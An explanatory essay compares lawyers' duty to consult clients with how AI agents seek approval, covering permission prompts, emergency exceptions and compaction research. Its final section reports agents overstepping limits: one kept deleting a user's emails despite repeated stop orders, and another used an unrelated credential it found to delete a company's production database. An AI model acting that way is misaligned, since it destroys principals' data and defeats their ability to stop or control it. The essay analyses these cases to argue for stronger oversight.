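# Lawyer-client consultation as a model for fast, high-volume AI agents, and where it breaks down

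## What lawyers must ask clients and how AI agents ask users

American rules of professional conduct require lawyers to consult their clients about important decisions in their cases. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or spending money. Lawyers and AI agents both act for someone else, called the principal. A lawyer's principal is the client, and an AI agent's is the person or organisation it acts for. As companies deployed more AI agents from 2025 onwards, legal scholars and AI developers looked to older relationships in which one party acts for another for help deciding when an agent should stop and ask.

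Suppose a company asks its outside lawyer to delete the old files from a shared drive that holds twenty years of records. She will open folders and sort them by date without asking permission. But she will ask why the company wants the files deleted, since cheaper storage and compliance with a privacy law call for different deletions. She will also ask whether anyone is suing the company or seems likely to, because destroying documents that bear on a lawsuit can be a crime. If there is a lawsuit and the company still wants the relevant documents destroyed, she has to tell it that she cannot help. She will also check with the company before paying a contractor to index everything and before destroying pension records that former employees may need. She will cover most of this in one conversation before she deletes anything.

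OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, warns of an AI agent that is given nearly the same task, cleaning up a user's desktop, and deletes all the files. In a longer example, a user wants to clear out newsletters and old promotional emails. The assistant in the approved reply points out that mistakes could be hard to undo, offers to archive the emails instead of deleting them, and proposes to show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully match this intended behaviour.

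Anthropic, a competing company, builds a pause for approval into Cowork, an agent that can work in folders on the user's computer. According to the help page *Use Claude Cowork safely*, Cowork shows a message before it permanently deletes any file, and the user must select "Allow". This applies in every mode, including the one that skips all other approvals.

The lawyer and the agent would both stop before deleting the files, but for different reasons. The lawyer stops because a decision belongs to the company or because she lacks a fact. Cowork stops because the operation is of a certain type. It will ask before deleting a worthless duplicate, but in its most permissive mode it can, without asking, move the only copy of a contract to a folder where nobody will look for it.

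### What the rules require

The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct bind lawyers only in states that adopt them, often with changes. Model Rule 1.2(a), reproduced in the association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), lets the client set the objectives of the representation. The client also decides whether to settle and, in a criminal case, how to plead, whether to give up a jury and whether to testify. The lawyer must consult the client about the means of reaching the objectives, and may also take any steps the client has impliedly authorised by handing over the job.

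Rule 1.4 in the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct* (2005) requires a lawyer to promptly raise anything that needs the client's informed consent, reasonably consult the client about how to pursue their goals, report on progress and answer reasonable requests for information. The lawyer must also speak up when the client expects help that the rules forbid, so if a company wants to shred evidence, its lawyer must discuss the request as well as refuse it. A separate paragraph requires the lawyer to explain enough for the client to make informed decisions. The rules define consulting as telling the client enough to understand why the matter is significant. Informed consent also requires the client to agree after the lawyer has explained the material risks and reasonable alternatives, and silence does not normally count as agreement.

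Lawyers don't always have to consult the client before acting. Under the comments to Rule 1.4, which guide lawyers without adding obligations, the timing depends on how important the action is and how feasible it is to reach the client. A lawyer in the middle of a trial, for example, may have to act first and tell the client afterwards.

These rules treat authority and consultation separately. Authority is the power to make a decision that binds the principal. Consultation means giving the principal the information needed to judge a decision, and a chance to respond, before acting. The Kansas Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.2 Scope of Representation* makes the separation unusually plain by requiring the lawyer to consult the client about the means "which the lawyer shall choose to pursue". An Arizona commentary, *Allocating Authority to Decide between Client and Lawyer*, similarly says that the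 lawyer need "only" consult the client about means. Another commentary, *RPC 1.2*, is stricter and says that a lawyer may not act on means without consulting first. That seems to go further than the text. Rule 1.4 requires the lawyer to consult "reasonably", and Rule 1.2(a) permits impliedly authorised steps, which would be of little use if the lawyer had to consult the client before sending each letter.

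Only the client may decide to settle, yet a settlement that the lawyer accepts without the client's consent can sometimes bind the client anyway. Milles (2016), in *Milles's Legal Ethics Recap*, a set of notes for law students, resolves the apparent contradiction by treating the lawyer's ethical duty and the agreement's legal effect as separate questions. Software has a similar but simpler gap between permission and effect. An agent with write access to the shared drive can delete the contracts whether or not anyone at the company agreed.

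Most everyday work relies on implied authority, the power to take steps that the principal did not name but that the task reasonably requires. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who tells a human agent to send a document by overnight mail without naming a carrier. The agent may pick one. If the principal sets a limit of $100 and wants delivery by 10 a.m., the agent probably has authority to choose a $95 courier over a $75 postal service with recent delivery problems. The agent does not have authority to spend $150 and would owe the $50 over the limit.

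### How an AI agent comes to ask

A language model on its own produces only text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are programs that can open a file, search the web or run a command. OpenAI describes a cycle in which the model generates a message addressed to a tool, the tool runs, and its output is added to the conversation. The model then runs again with that output, and the cycle repeats until the model generates a message that ends its turn. On the shared drive, the agent might list the folders, read a sample, search for files that nobody has opened since 2010, create an archive, move several thousand files into it and delete the duplicates. Each result can change the next step, so the sequence need not be fixed at the start.

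Before a tool acts on the model's request, the product can show the user a permission prompt, a message asking them to approve or refuse that one action. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, an agent for programmers, the prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and a question about whether to proceed. The user can answer yes, yes and don't ask again about similar commands, yes and switch to a mode that asks less often, or no. On most prompts the user can also type a comment, and if they refuse the action, the model receives the comment as the reason.

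Whether the user sees an approval prompt depends first on the kind of action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, Anthropic requires approval for shell commands and file changes but not for reading files. Users and their employers can add rules that allow a command, forbid it or force a prompt. A rule that forbids a command overrides one that forces a prompt, and both override one that allows it. The program around the model enforces these rules, so telling the model to be careful affects what it attempts but not what the program allows.

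For shell commands, the check examines the command's text. A search for old files with the standard "find" command runs without a prompt, but adding "-delete" triggers one in Manual mode. The text is a sensible but imperfect proxy for risk. Anthropic warns that a rule blocking one way of writing a command can miss another. The check also cannot distinguish files the company needs from those it doesn't.

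How often Claude Code asks the user depends as much on the permission mode as on the rules. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists one mode that allows file edits without asking, one that blocks edits until the user approves a plan, and one that drops almost all prompts. In "auto" mode, a classifier (here a second AI model) reviews actions in the user's place and decides which to allow and which to block. Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans now normally start in auto mode, so many users will see few prompts unless they change the setting. Every mode still stops some actions, including attempts to remove certain critical directories.

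The model can also ask in ordinary words, and developers have changed their minds about how often it should. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that worked through a web browser. Futurism quoted OpenAI's rule that Operator should seek approval before "any significant action", such as placing an order or sending an email, which is close to a lawyer's test of importance. By October 2025 OpenAI was calling confirmation of every step "often impractical" and warning that trivial confirmations could train users to approve everything. It now wants the agent and the user to agree at the start on what the agent may do and when it must pause.

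In its published constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic wants Claude to ask for clarification when there is genuine ambiguity, but counts checking in more than necessary on simple tasks as a fault. Rule 1.4 sets a minimum for consultation but no maximum, though clients who pay by the hour may limit it themselves.

### What consultation does for the principal

The most basic benefit of consultation is learning facts that aren't in the files. The lawyer cannot learn from the shared drive that the company is about to sell a subsidiary and that the buyer will want its contracts, so someone has to tell her. An AI agent can read far more folders than she can, but it still won't find a fact that nobody wrote down.

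Consultation also keeps the work directed at the principal's aims. According to the comments in the Minnesota Supreme Court's rules, lawyers usually defer to clients on expense and on harm to third persons, even though both look like questions of means, presumably because the answers depend on what the client cares about. Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent whose user wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and picks the $450 offer because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. If the agent had to show the user both offers, it could not do this without the user knowing.

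Asking also gives the user a chance to catch a bad plan before it runs. A finance director might point out, for example, that deleting everything older than seven years could remove the records of a thirty-year lease. The agent can also make a mistake in carrying out the plan. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said that a handful of reports of unexpected deletions mostly involved sessions with full access on and protections off, in which the model deleted the user's home directory by mistake (quoted in Willison 2026). An approval prompt might have prevented this if the user understood the command on the screen.

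Finally, consultation can leave a record of who agreed to what. Minnesota requires written confirmation of some kinds of consent, such as consent to certain conflicts of interest, but Rules 1.2(a) and 1.4 don't generally require it. OpenAI wants a structured record of each agent's agreed limits, with fields for permitted tools, latest time and maximum cost, so that the platform can enforce and audit them. Claude Code saves some "don't ask again" answers as rules in a settings file, which shows that someone pressed yes but not what they understood. A record may also benefit the agent's provider as well as the user. Anthropic tells Cowork users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, and a log of approvals would support that position.

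### The proposal to borrow from law, and what it assumes

Lawyers are one kind of agent under agency law, which governs anyone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under that person's control. The agent is a fiduciary, who must put the principal's interests first. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) proposes agency law, together with the economic theory of delegation, as a framework for AI agents. Kolt's example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, which raises the question of whether the agent must come back for consent, and if so, when and how often. Kolt thinks agency law identifies the right problems, but doubts that its usual remedies will work on AI agents, given their speed and scale.

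Riedl and Desai say implied authority closely matches the familiar AI problem that no instruction can list everything a system should and should not do. They argue that developers should add a duty of loyalty to the user, but caution that software agents differ from human ones. Anthropic already uses the legal term "principals" for the parties Claude acts for, which are Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. The broader idea that people should supervise agents has wide support. A statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), with more than 100 contributors, includes human oversight among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents.

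Supervision by consultation is a narrower proposal. It requires that there is time to ask, that the questions are few enough to think about, that the principal can judge the answer once someone explains it, and that the agent faces a penalty for not asking. Lawyers can mostly take these conditions for granted. How well the duty to consult carries over to an AI agent depends on which of them hold in a given case.

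Under the comments to Rule 1.4, reprinted in the New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.4. Client Communications*, a lawyer should review the important provisions of a negotiated proposal with the client "when there is time to explain". A settlement offer can usually wait for a telephone call, but an AI agent may be ready for its next action in seconds, and every wait for an answer loses some of the speed that made the agent worth using.

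The same comments already allow a lawyer and a client with many routine matters to arrange limited or occasional reporting. Rule 1.2(a) names only a few decisions that are reserved for the client, while an agent working on the shared drive could take hundreds of actions in an afternoon.

Under the comments, a lawyer's explanations should suit "a comprehending and responsible adult", and when the client is an organisation, they should go to the appropriate officials. A permission prompt goes to whoever is using the software. At the company with the shared drive, that could be a trainee who has no authority to decide which records to keep and does not know what the command does.

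A lawyer who breaks the Minnesota Supreme Court's rules can be disciplined, and the severity depends on factors such as wilfulness and earlier violations. The rules are not meant as a basis for lawsuits, but a court may treat a breach as evidence that the lawyer fell short of the proper standard. A lawyer who destroys a client's records without asking therefore risks her licence. An AI agent has no licence, and Riedl and Desai note that it cannot face the financial or criminal penalties that discipline human agents.

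## Acting without asking in the middle of a trial

Time to ask is the condition for consultation that lawyers most visibly lack in court. When a prosecutor asks a witness what the neighbours were saying about the defendant, the defence lawyer has a second or two to object before the jury hears the answer. She cannot explain the law on second-hand testimony to her client and wait for his view. Under the exigency exception in legal ethics, a lawyer may act without prior consultation when a decision cannot wait. An AI agent that is ready for its next action every few seconds might seem to need this exception constantly.

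### What the exception allows

Comment 3 to Rule 1.4, which the New Hampshire Judicial Branch reprints, contains the exception. The lawyer has to weigh how important an action is against how feasible it is to consult the client. She may not need to discuss a trivial step even if the client is sitting beside her, but an important one may justify a lot of trouble to find him. If a trial leaves no time to consult him, she can act first, but she must make a reasonable effort to tell him afterwards what she did.

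Comment 3 may excuse a lawyer from consulting her client in advance when time is short, but only about means. For decisions that belong to the client, comment 2 requires the lawyer to get consent before acting, unless earlier discussions have settled what the client wants, and it has no exception for urgency. Suppose a prosecutor offers a plea bargain five minutes before the jury returns. The lawyer can accept if her client has already told her that he would take those terms. Otherwise she has to find him, and if she can't, she has to let the offer lapse.

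LawShelf, which offers online law courses, applies comment 3 to a negotiation. A lawyer called Otter has been bargaining for days when the other side's lawyer says he has only five minutes left to talk before he leaves on a trip until the following week. LawShelf concludes that Otter may decide without first calling the client, Flounder, as long as he promptly tells Flounder what happened. This seems to give Otter too much leeway, because five minutes is long enough for a telephone call, and LawShelf says there would be no harm in having a paralegal call Flounder on another line. If the decision is whether to settle, comment 2 rules out accepting without Flounder's consent, even with a five-minute deadline.

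Some jurisdictions keep an older version of the exception. The Kansas Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.4 Communication* allows for "practical exigency" in a single sentence that does not mention trials, the importance of the action, or a duty to report afterwards. The sentence before it lets a lawyer and client arrange limited reporting on routine matters, so someone reading quickly could take the two together as general permission to act without consulting the client. Kansas lawyers must still report, because the rule itself requires them to keep clients reasonably informed, even clients who have delegated authority. The newer wording puts the permission and the duty side by side, which makes the duty harder to forget.

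The D.C. Bar's *Rule 1.4* contains the same sentence as the Kansas rule and adds guidance on trials. A lawyer does enough if she consults the client before the trial on significant issues she can anticipate, and during the trial as far as is practical. A defence lawyer usually knows weeks ahead that she will have to decide how hard to cross-examine the victim's mother, so she can't wait to discuss this with the client until the mother is in the witness box and then say there was no time.

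### Why courts let the lawyer run the trial

Chief Justice Burger made the argument from lack of time most plainly in his concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Wainwright v. Sykes* (1977). He wrote that a trial does not permit the interruptions needed if clients had to approve each of its "myriad tactical decisions". Sykes's lawyer had not objected when Florida used his client's statement to the police. Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought this was probably a mistake rather than a tactic. He wanted clients to take part in tactical decisions "where possible", and Burger replied that such a vague standard would be unmanageable. Comment 3 now requires lawyers to make much the same judgement about whether consulting is feasible, but a breach leads to discipline for the lawyer, not a new hearing for the client.

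Eleven years later the Court gave lawyers broad power over trials in a case that involved no emergency. A jury had convicted Ray Taylor of attempting to murder a man in a Chicago street fight. Before the trial, the prosecution had asked for a list of defence witnesses, and Taylor's lawyer left Alfred Wormley off it. On the second day of the trial, after the two main prosecution witnesses had finished, the lawyer asked to add him. He told the judge that he had only just heard of Wormley, then admitted that Taylor had mentioned him some time before but said that nobody could find him. Wormley came to court the next morning and, with the jury out of the room, described seeing the victim with guns and warning Taylor. He also said that the lawyer had visited him at home the week before the trial. The judge found a wilful breach of the rules, doubted Wormley's story and refused to let the jury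 hear it.

Taylor argued that he should not suffer for his lawyer's misconduct. In *Taylor v. Illinois* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to three. The majority held that a lawyer must have "full authority to manage the conduct of the trial", because the adversary process would not work if clients had to approve every tactical decision. The client therefore has to accept the consequences when the lawyer decides not to call or cross-examine a witness. The majority made exceptions for lawyers who fall below the constitutional minimum and for certain basic rights, which a lawyer cannot give up without the client's informed and public consent. It also worried that a judge could hardly find out whether the lawyer or the client was to blame, because their conversations are confidential. Brennan, dissenting again, would have let the jury hear Wormley unless there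 was evidence that Taylor was personally involved in hiding him.

Taylor's lawyer had days to add a name to a list, so he was not rushed. The Court was deciding who bore the consequences, so it did not ask whether he could have consulted Taylor. Its ruling is about authority, not the duty to consult.

Time pressure played even less of a part in the U.S. Supreme Court case *New York v. Hill* (2000). Michael Hill was a prisoner in Ohio whom New York wanted to try for murder and robbery. Under an agreement that 48 states have joined, New York had 180 days to bring him to trial once he asked for one. At a hearing on 9 January 1995, with 167 days gone, a prosecutor proposed a trial date of 1 May. The judge asked the defence lawyer, who answered, "That will be fine, Your Honor." In April, Hill asked the court to dismiss the charges because the limit had passed. The court refused, and a jury convicted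 him. New York's highest court then ordered the charges dismissed, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that the lawyer's agreement had bound Hill.

The Court reasoned that only the lawyer could tell whether a delay would help the defence or whether the defence could be ready sooner. It said that requiring the defendant's express assent to routine and repetitive scheduling decisions would "consume time to no apparent purpose". *Allocation of Authority Between Lawyer & Client in Criminal Trial* (Rudin and Emanuel, 2005) notes that the Court also repeated its 1988 statement about the lawyer's full authority to manage the trial.

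Hill's case offers more support than comment 3 to a developer who wants an AI agent to ask less often. An agent sorting a shared drive also makes routine, repetitive decisions, and its user may have no view on most of them. But a decision that looks routine to the person making it can be the most important one in the case. With six words, Hill's lawyer gave up an argument that might have ended the murder prosecution and barred New York from charging Hill again.

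### The client who would not answer

Joe Elton Nixon's lawyer had time to consult his client, and did, but could not get an answer. Nixon faced the death penalty for the murder of a woman in Florida in 1984. He had confessed in detail, and several witnesses and a palm print supported the confession. His public defender, Michael Corin, offered guilty pleas in exchange for a life sentence, but the prosecutors refused. Corin decided that the best remaining plan was to admit to the jury that Nixon had killed her, so that the jurors would still believe Corin when he argued that a mentally ill man should not be executed. He tried to explain the plan to Nixon at least three times, but Nixon neither approved nor objected. Corin went ahead, and the jury convicted Nixon and recommended death.

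Florida's supreme court ordered a new trial because it considered the admission equivalent to a guilty plea, for which a client's silence is not enough. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Florida v. Nixon* (2004). Nixon had kept the rights that a plea gives up, since the state still had to prove its case, Corin could cross-examine its witnesses, and Nixon could appeal. Corin had a duty to explain the strategy and had done so. He would have needed Nixon's express consent to enter a guilty plea, but no blanket rule requires that consent when a lawyer has explained a strategy like this one and the client doesn't respond. Courts should then ask only whether the strategy was reasonable.

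The result is different when the client objects. Robert McCoy, charged with killing three members of his estranged wife's family, insisted that he was innocent and opposed any admission of guilt, in private and in open court. His lawyer still told the jury that McCoy was the killer, hoping to save his life. In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered a new trial without requiring McCoy to show that the admission had harmed him. The Court held that the decision to maintain his innocence was his to make, however poor his chances.

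*Nixon* is a poor justification for an AI agent that continues when nobody answers its permission prompt. Corin knew that Nixon had received the explanation, because he had given it to him in person, whereas a user who doesn't answer a prompt may not have seen it. Corin also couldn't wait, because the trial would start whether or not Nixon spoke. Arguing to the jury that Nixon was innocent would also have been a choice, and Corin thought it was a worse one. An agent that gets no reply about deleting twenty years of records can leave them in place.

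### What keeps the exception within bounds

It is tolerable for a lawyer to act without asking her client in court partly because the judge and the opposing lawyer set the pace, rather than the lawyer herself. If she doesn't object to a question right away, the witness will answer it. Thinking faster doesn't give her more freedom to act without her client.

The lawyer makes many decisions alone, as Burger's "myriad" suggests, but fewer of them are important surprises. A trial lasts days or weeks in a case that may last more than a year, and a lawyer who follows the D.C. Bar's guidance will have discussed the main choices with her client before the trial begins. The client is also usually in the room, where he sees much of what she does and can pass her a note or whisper that the witness is lying. She rarely has to wait long to report to him afterwards. OpenJurist's *Perry v. D Leeke* describes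 an earlier Supreme Court decision, *Geders v. United States* (1976), which held that a trial judge had violated a defendant's right to counsel by forbidding him to talk to his lawyer overnight. They could have used the evening to go over the day's events and plan the next day's tactics.

A judge watches all this, but mostly for breaches of procedure. Taylor's judge caught the late witness and questioned the lawyer about him in open court. Hill's judge asked only whether 1 May suited the defence, and nobody seems to have thought of the 180-day limit.

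Other courts can review the transcript afterwards, but this protection is slow and fairly weak. Nixon was tried in 1985, and the question of whether Corin's strategy was lawful reached the Supreme Court 19 years later. A defendant who complains about his lawyer must normally show both that the work was unreasonable and that it harmed his case. In his *Sykes* dissent, Brennan mentioned an appeals court that had found a lawyer competent even though the lawyer tended to fall asleep during the trial. Still, review can lead to a new trial, so a decision a lawyer makes in court without consulting the client is often less final than it seems.

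### Emergencies outside the courtroom

Lawyers sometimes face emergencies when neither a judge nor the client is present. *Legal Ethics and Emergency Lawyering* (Mogill, 2020) considers Michigan lawyers who wanted to get clients out of jail as the coronavirus spread. Visiting the jail was dangerous, other ways of reaching the clients were limited, and each day of delay increased the risk of infection. Some lawyers had to choose between waiting and filing for release without the client's approval or all the facts.

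Mogill argues that filing was permissible because the danger was real and the clients could not make their wishes known in time. He also argues that the lawyers could correct any mistakes in the papers later, that the clients would very probably have agreed, and that filing a motion intruded on their decisions as little as possible. He adds in a note that the lawyer must not have caused the emergency. A lawyer who runs out of time because she failed to prepare has no excuse for skipping the consultation and may face discipline or a lawsuit.

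The rules contain no general emergency clause, so Mogill builds his argument from provisions on related subjects. One lets a lawyer help in an emergency with a matter outside her competence, but only as far as reasonably necessary. The New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *NYSBA Proposed Rules of Professional Conduct* quotes the reason for the limit, which is that "ill-considered action under emergency conditions" can harm the client. Another provision applies to people with seriously diminished capacity who face imminent and irreparable harm and have nobody else to act for them. A lawyer may take legal action for such a person only as needed to keep things as they are or otherwise prevent the harm.

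Agents who are not lawyers have a similar power. According to Saylor Academy's *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency*, an agent who meets unforeseen circumstances and cannot practicably reach the principal may do what is reasonably necessary to prevent a substantial loss. The Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013), a provision that dates from 1895, goes further and lets an agent disobey instructions when this is clearly in the principal's interest and there is not enough time to communicate.

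### Urgency that an AI agent creates for itself

Most of the time pressure on an AI agent comes from its own speed. The agent working on the shared drive may be ready to delete a folder two seconds after reading it, but the folder has been there since 2009 and will still be there in the morning. If the agent stops to ask, nobody else takes the next step in its place. It can save its progress and work on other folders while it waits.

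Whether a situation is an emergency depends on how soon serious harm will occur if the agent does nothing and how long it will take to get an answer from the principal. The agent has a reason to act alone only if the answer would come too late to prevent the harm. The agent's own speed does not affect this, so a model that runs ten times faster next year will have no more emergencies on the shared drive than it has now.

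If developers instead compared the user's reply time with the agent's working pace, the exception would cover almost every action, because no user can read and answer a question in two seconds and asking would count as infeasible. The agent would need permission only for actions it happened to take slowly. Comment 3 also requires the lawyer to consider how important the action is, but importance would no longer affect whether the agent had to ask.

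If a job raises twenty questions and the user takes half an hour to answer each one, the agent spends ten hours waiting. A user who starts the job at bedtime may find in the morning that it stopped at 11.05 p.m. These delays are a good reason to ask fewer questions or to ask them together at the start, as the lawyer did before she touched the drive. But they do not make any single deletion urgent, just as a lawyer who wants to finish by Friday cannot rely on comment 3 to skip a call to her client.

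Some tasks do have short deadlines set by other people. An agent bidding in an online auction may have three seconds to respond to a rival, too little time for its principal to approve each bid. But the principal knew about that limit before the auction began. Under the D.C. Bar's approach, they should settle foreseeable decisions in advance, in this case by agreeing on a maximum price. If the agent has one second left and can win only by exceeding that price, it should let the rival win.

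AI agents also lack most of the other conditions that limit the exception in court. An agent takes so many actions that occasions to act without asking would not be rare. Its user is often elsewhere, since much of an agent's appeal is not having to watch it. No one as independent as a judge is present to question an odd step. An appeals court that finds a serious error can order a new trial. A log may let someone review an agent's work later, but the review can't restore a deleted file if there was no other copy.

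### An attack at 3 a.m.

In an emergency, an agent that always waited for permission would sometimes do serious damage by waiting. Suppose the same company has an AI agent that watches its systems overnight and can suspend accounts. At 3 a.m. the agent notices that the account of a clerk who is on holiday has logged in from an unfamiliar address and is encrypting files on the shared drive, which is how extortionists lock up a company's data before demanding payment. The account is encrypting 400 files a minute, and the drive holds 120,000. The IT manager is asleep with her phone on silent and will wake at 6.30. If the agent waits for her, the attacker will have encrypted 84,000 files by then, or 70 per cent of the drive. Even ten minutes spent trying to ring her would let the attacker encrypt another 4,000.

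Here an outsider has set the deadline, and the manager's answer would come hours too late. The agent should suspend the clerk's account immediately and call the manager at the same time. If files are still changing, it can block all changes to the drive until someone checks. It can also save a copy of the system logs to help people work out what happened. These steps meet Mogill's tests fairly easily. Almost any company would agree to them, they interfere with little, and the manager can undo them in a few minutes if the agent has misread the situation.

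The agent may well have misread the situation. The strange login could belong to a contractor whom the manager hired to make encrypted backups, and if she arranged it by telephone, the agent would have no way of knowing. In that case, the contractor loses a night's work if the agent suspends the account. Wiping the clerk's computer could destroy the company's only copy of something, as well as the evidence of how the attacker got in. Nobody has checked the agent's judgement that there is an emergency, so it should act alone only in ways that the company can recover from if that judgement is wrong.

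The exception would therefore not cover an action that is impossible or very hard to undo when a reversible one would hold off the harm until morning. The agent should not delete the account, pay a ransom or restore last week's backup over files that people have changed since. It should not break into the attacker's server, which could be a crime and could damage an innocent company whose machine the attacker has taken over. Nor should it use the emergency to make other improvements that can wait until the manager is awake, such as replacing every employee's password.

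This rule is stricter than the one for trial lawyers, who routinely take irreversible steps. A lawyer cannot take back a disastrous question once the jury has heard the answer. But saying nothing in court is often just as irreversible, and she works in front of a judge and her client. The overnight agent works alone and can usually find a step that keeps the choice open.

Whether a step is reversible depends on its effects as well as on the command. Blocking changes to the drive takes one setting, which the manager can switch back, but if the company runs a clinic whose night nurses record drug doses on that drive, an hour of blocked changes could injure a patient. Sometimes the only way to stop an attack will be to shut down a server and lose unsaved work. The lawyers' standard of reasonable necessity would probably allow a small, certain loss to prevent a much larger one. But a company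 can expect such cases, and it would do better to decide how to handle them before it leaves the agent in charge overnight than to rely on the agent to weigh the harms at the time.

Adding Montana's rule on disobedience would be dangerous. Suppose the manager had told the agent never to suspend accounts, because a false alarm once locked out the whole sales team. Under a rule like Montana's, the agent could override her whenever it judged that this was clearly in the company's interest and that there was no time to ask. It is most likely to be wrong about those two things, and nobody is awake to correct it. An agent told not to use the obvious remedy should look for another, such as blocking changes to the drive, and keep calling the manager.

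The duty to report afterwards carries over to AI agents more easily than anything else in comment 3. A lawyer may have to wait for a recess to explain herself, but an agent can message the manager in the same second that it suspends the account. The agent should report what it saw, what it did, how to reverse it and what it has left for the manager to decide. The report needs to reach her as an alert, and preferably reach a deputy as well, because she won't see a line in a log of several hundred routine actions unless she looks for it. Once she is awake and answering, the emergency no longer excuses the agent from asking, and she can decide whether to wipe the clerk's computer.

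## Two AI agents that deleted data without asking

The overnight security agent could act alone because an attacker had set the deadline. In two widely reported cases from 2026, AI agents deleted data when nothing was urgent. In February, an agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, even though she had told it to wait for her approval. In April, another agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

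### The instruction that disappeared

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that she ran on a Mac mini and instructed by chat from her phone. She had tried it for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she asked it to check her real inbox too, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

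The agent started deleting anyway. Yue posted her chat log, which Willison (2026) describes on his blog. At 6.00 p.m. she asked what was going on. At 6.01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6.02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6.03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one labelled "Nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February except messages on a keep list. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down the agent's processes.

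Nearly everything known about the incident comes from Yue. Krebs on Security (2026) retells her posts, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports more cautiously that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. Her log supports the order of events and shows that the commands moved messages to the trash, so she may have been able to recover them.

Yue blamed context compaction for the loss of her instruction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, and everything an agent reads and writes during a job counts towards the limit. When the history gets too long, the program that runs the model has a model summarise the older messages, then continues with the summary in their place. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the full history stays on disk and only the text sent to the model changes, so an instruction can still be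 saved on the user's computer after the model has stopped receiving it.

A small inbox may never fill the context window, so Yue's weeks of trials probably never tested compaction. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, responded to the incident by asking how anyone could make sure that such agents are "rigorously tested" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). A proper test of an agent that must wait for approval would have to run long enough to trigger compaction, preferably several times.

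Yue's explanation is plausible, but she did not claim it was certain. Before the incident she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and she thought she might have missed one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation to test whether compaction could have this effect. They gave an agent a mailbox of 460 emails and instructed it to suggest deletions but not act until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted user wrote "Keep going" or something similar, without approving any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

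The summary omitted the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those. It deleted emails in only two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction. The difference is large, but the researchers produced the 100 sessions by continuing just 20 summaries five times each, so a few bad summaries could account for much of it. When the researchers reran the sessions with the instruction repeated straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of them. In one case it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

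The agent in that experiment ran on gpt-oss-120b, a much weaker model than the best ones of 2026. But *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code. Summaries dropped 6 per cent of the features that users had asked for and 37 per cent of their instructions about what not to do. The researchers suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it doesn't need the prohibitions. The half-written program may also contain traces of a forgotten feature, but it has no trace of an instruction such as "leave the billing code alone".

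Models differ a good deal in how many rules they leave out of their summaries. In another of Salle and colleagues' tests, the task came with three rules against cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of about half a rule per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out nearly all three, even though the models were explicitly asked to include constraints that should persist.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

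The PocketOS deletion happened on the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026. (The article reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Report 7311* (2026) gives the date as Friday 25 April, but the 25th was a Saturday.) The company's founder, Crane, describes it in a post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He was using Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with login credentials.

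The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (the cloud equivalent of a hard disk) at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an access key and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single command, and nine seconds later, by Crane's account, the production database that customers relied on was gone, along with the backups Railway kept on the same volume.

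On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental firms to collect cars, but the firms had no record of these customers. Crane restored a backup from three months earlier and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

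Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The deletion command had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate disaster backups off site.

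Crane accused Cursor of advertising protections that had failed, but thought Railway's failures were arguably worse. Railway's API, the interface through which other programs send it commands, had deleted a live database without requiring confirmation. He had received no warning of how much the API key allowed its holder to do, and he objected to Railway using the word "backups" for copies stored on the same volume as the data. He wanted a confirmation step that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner.

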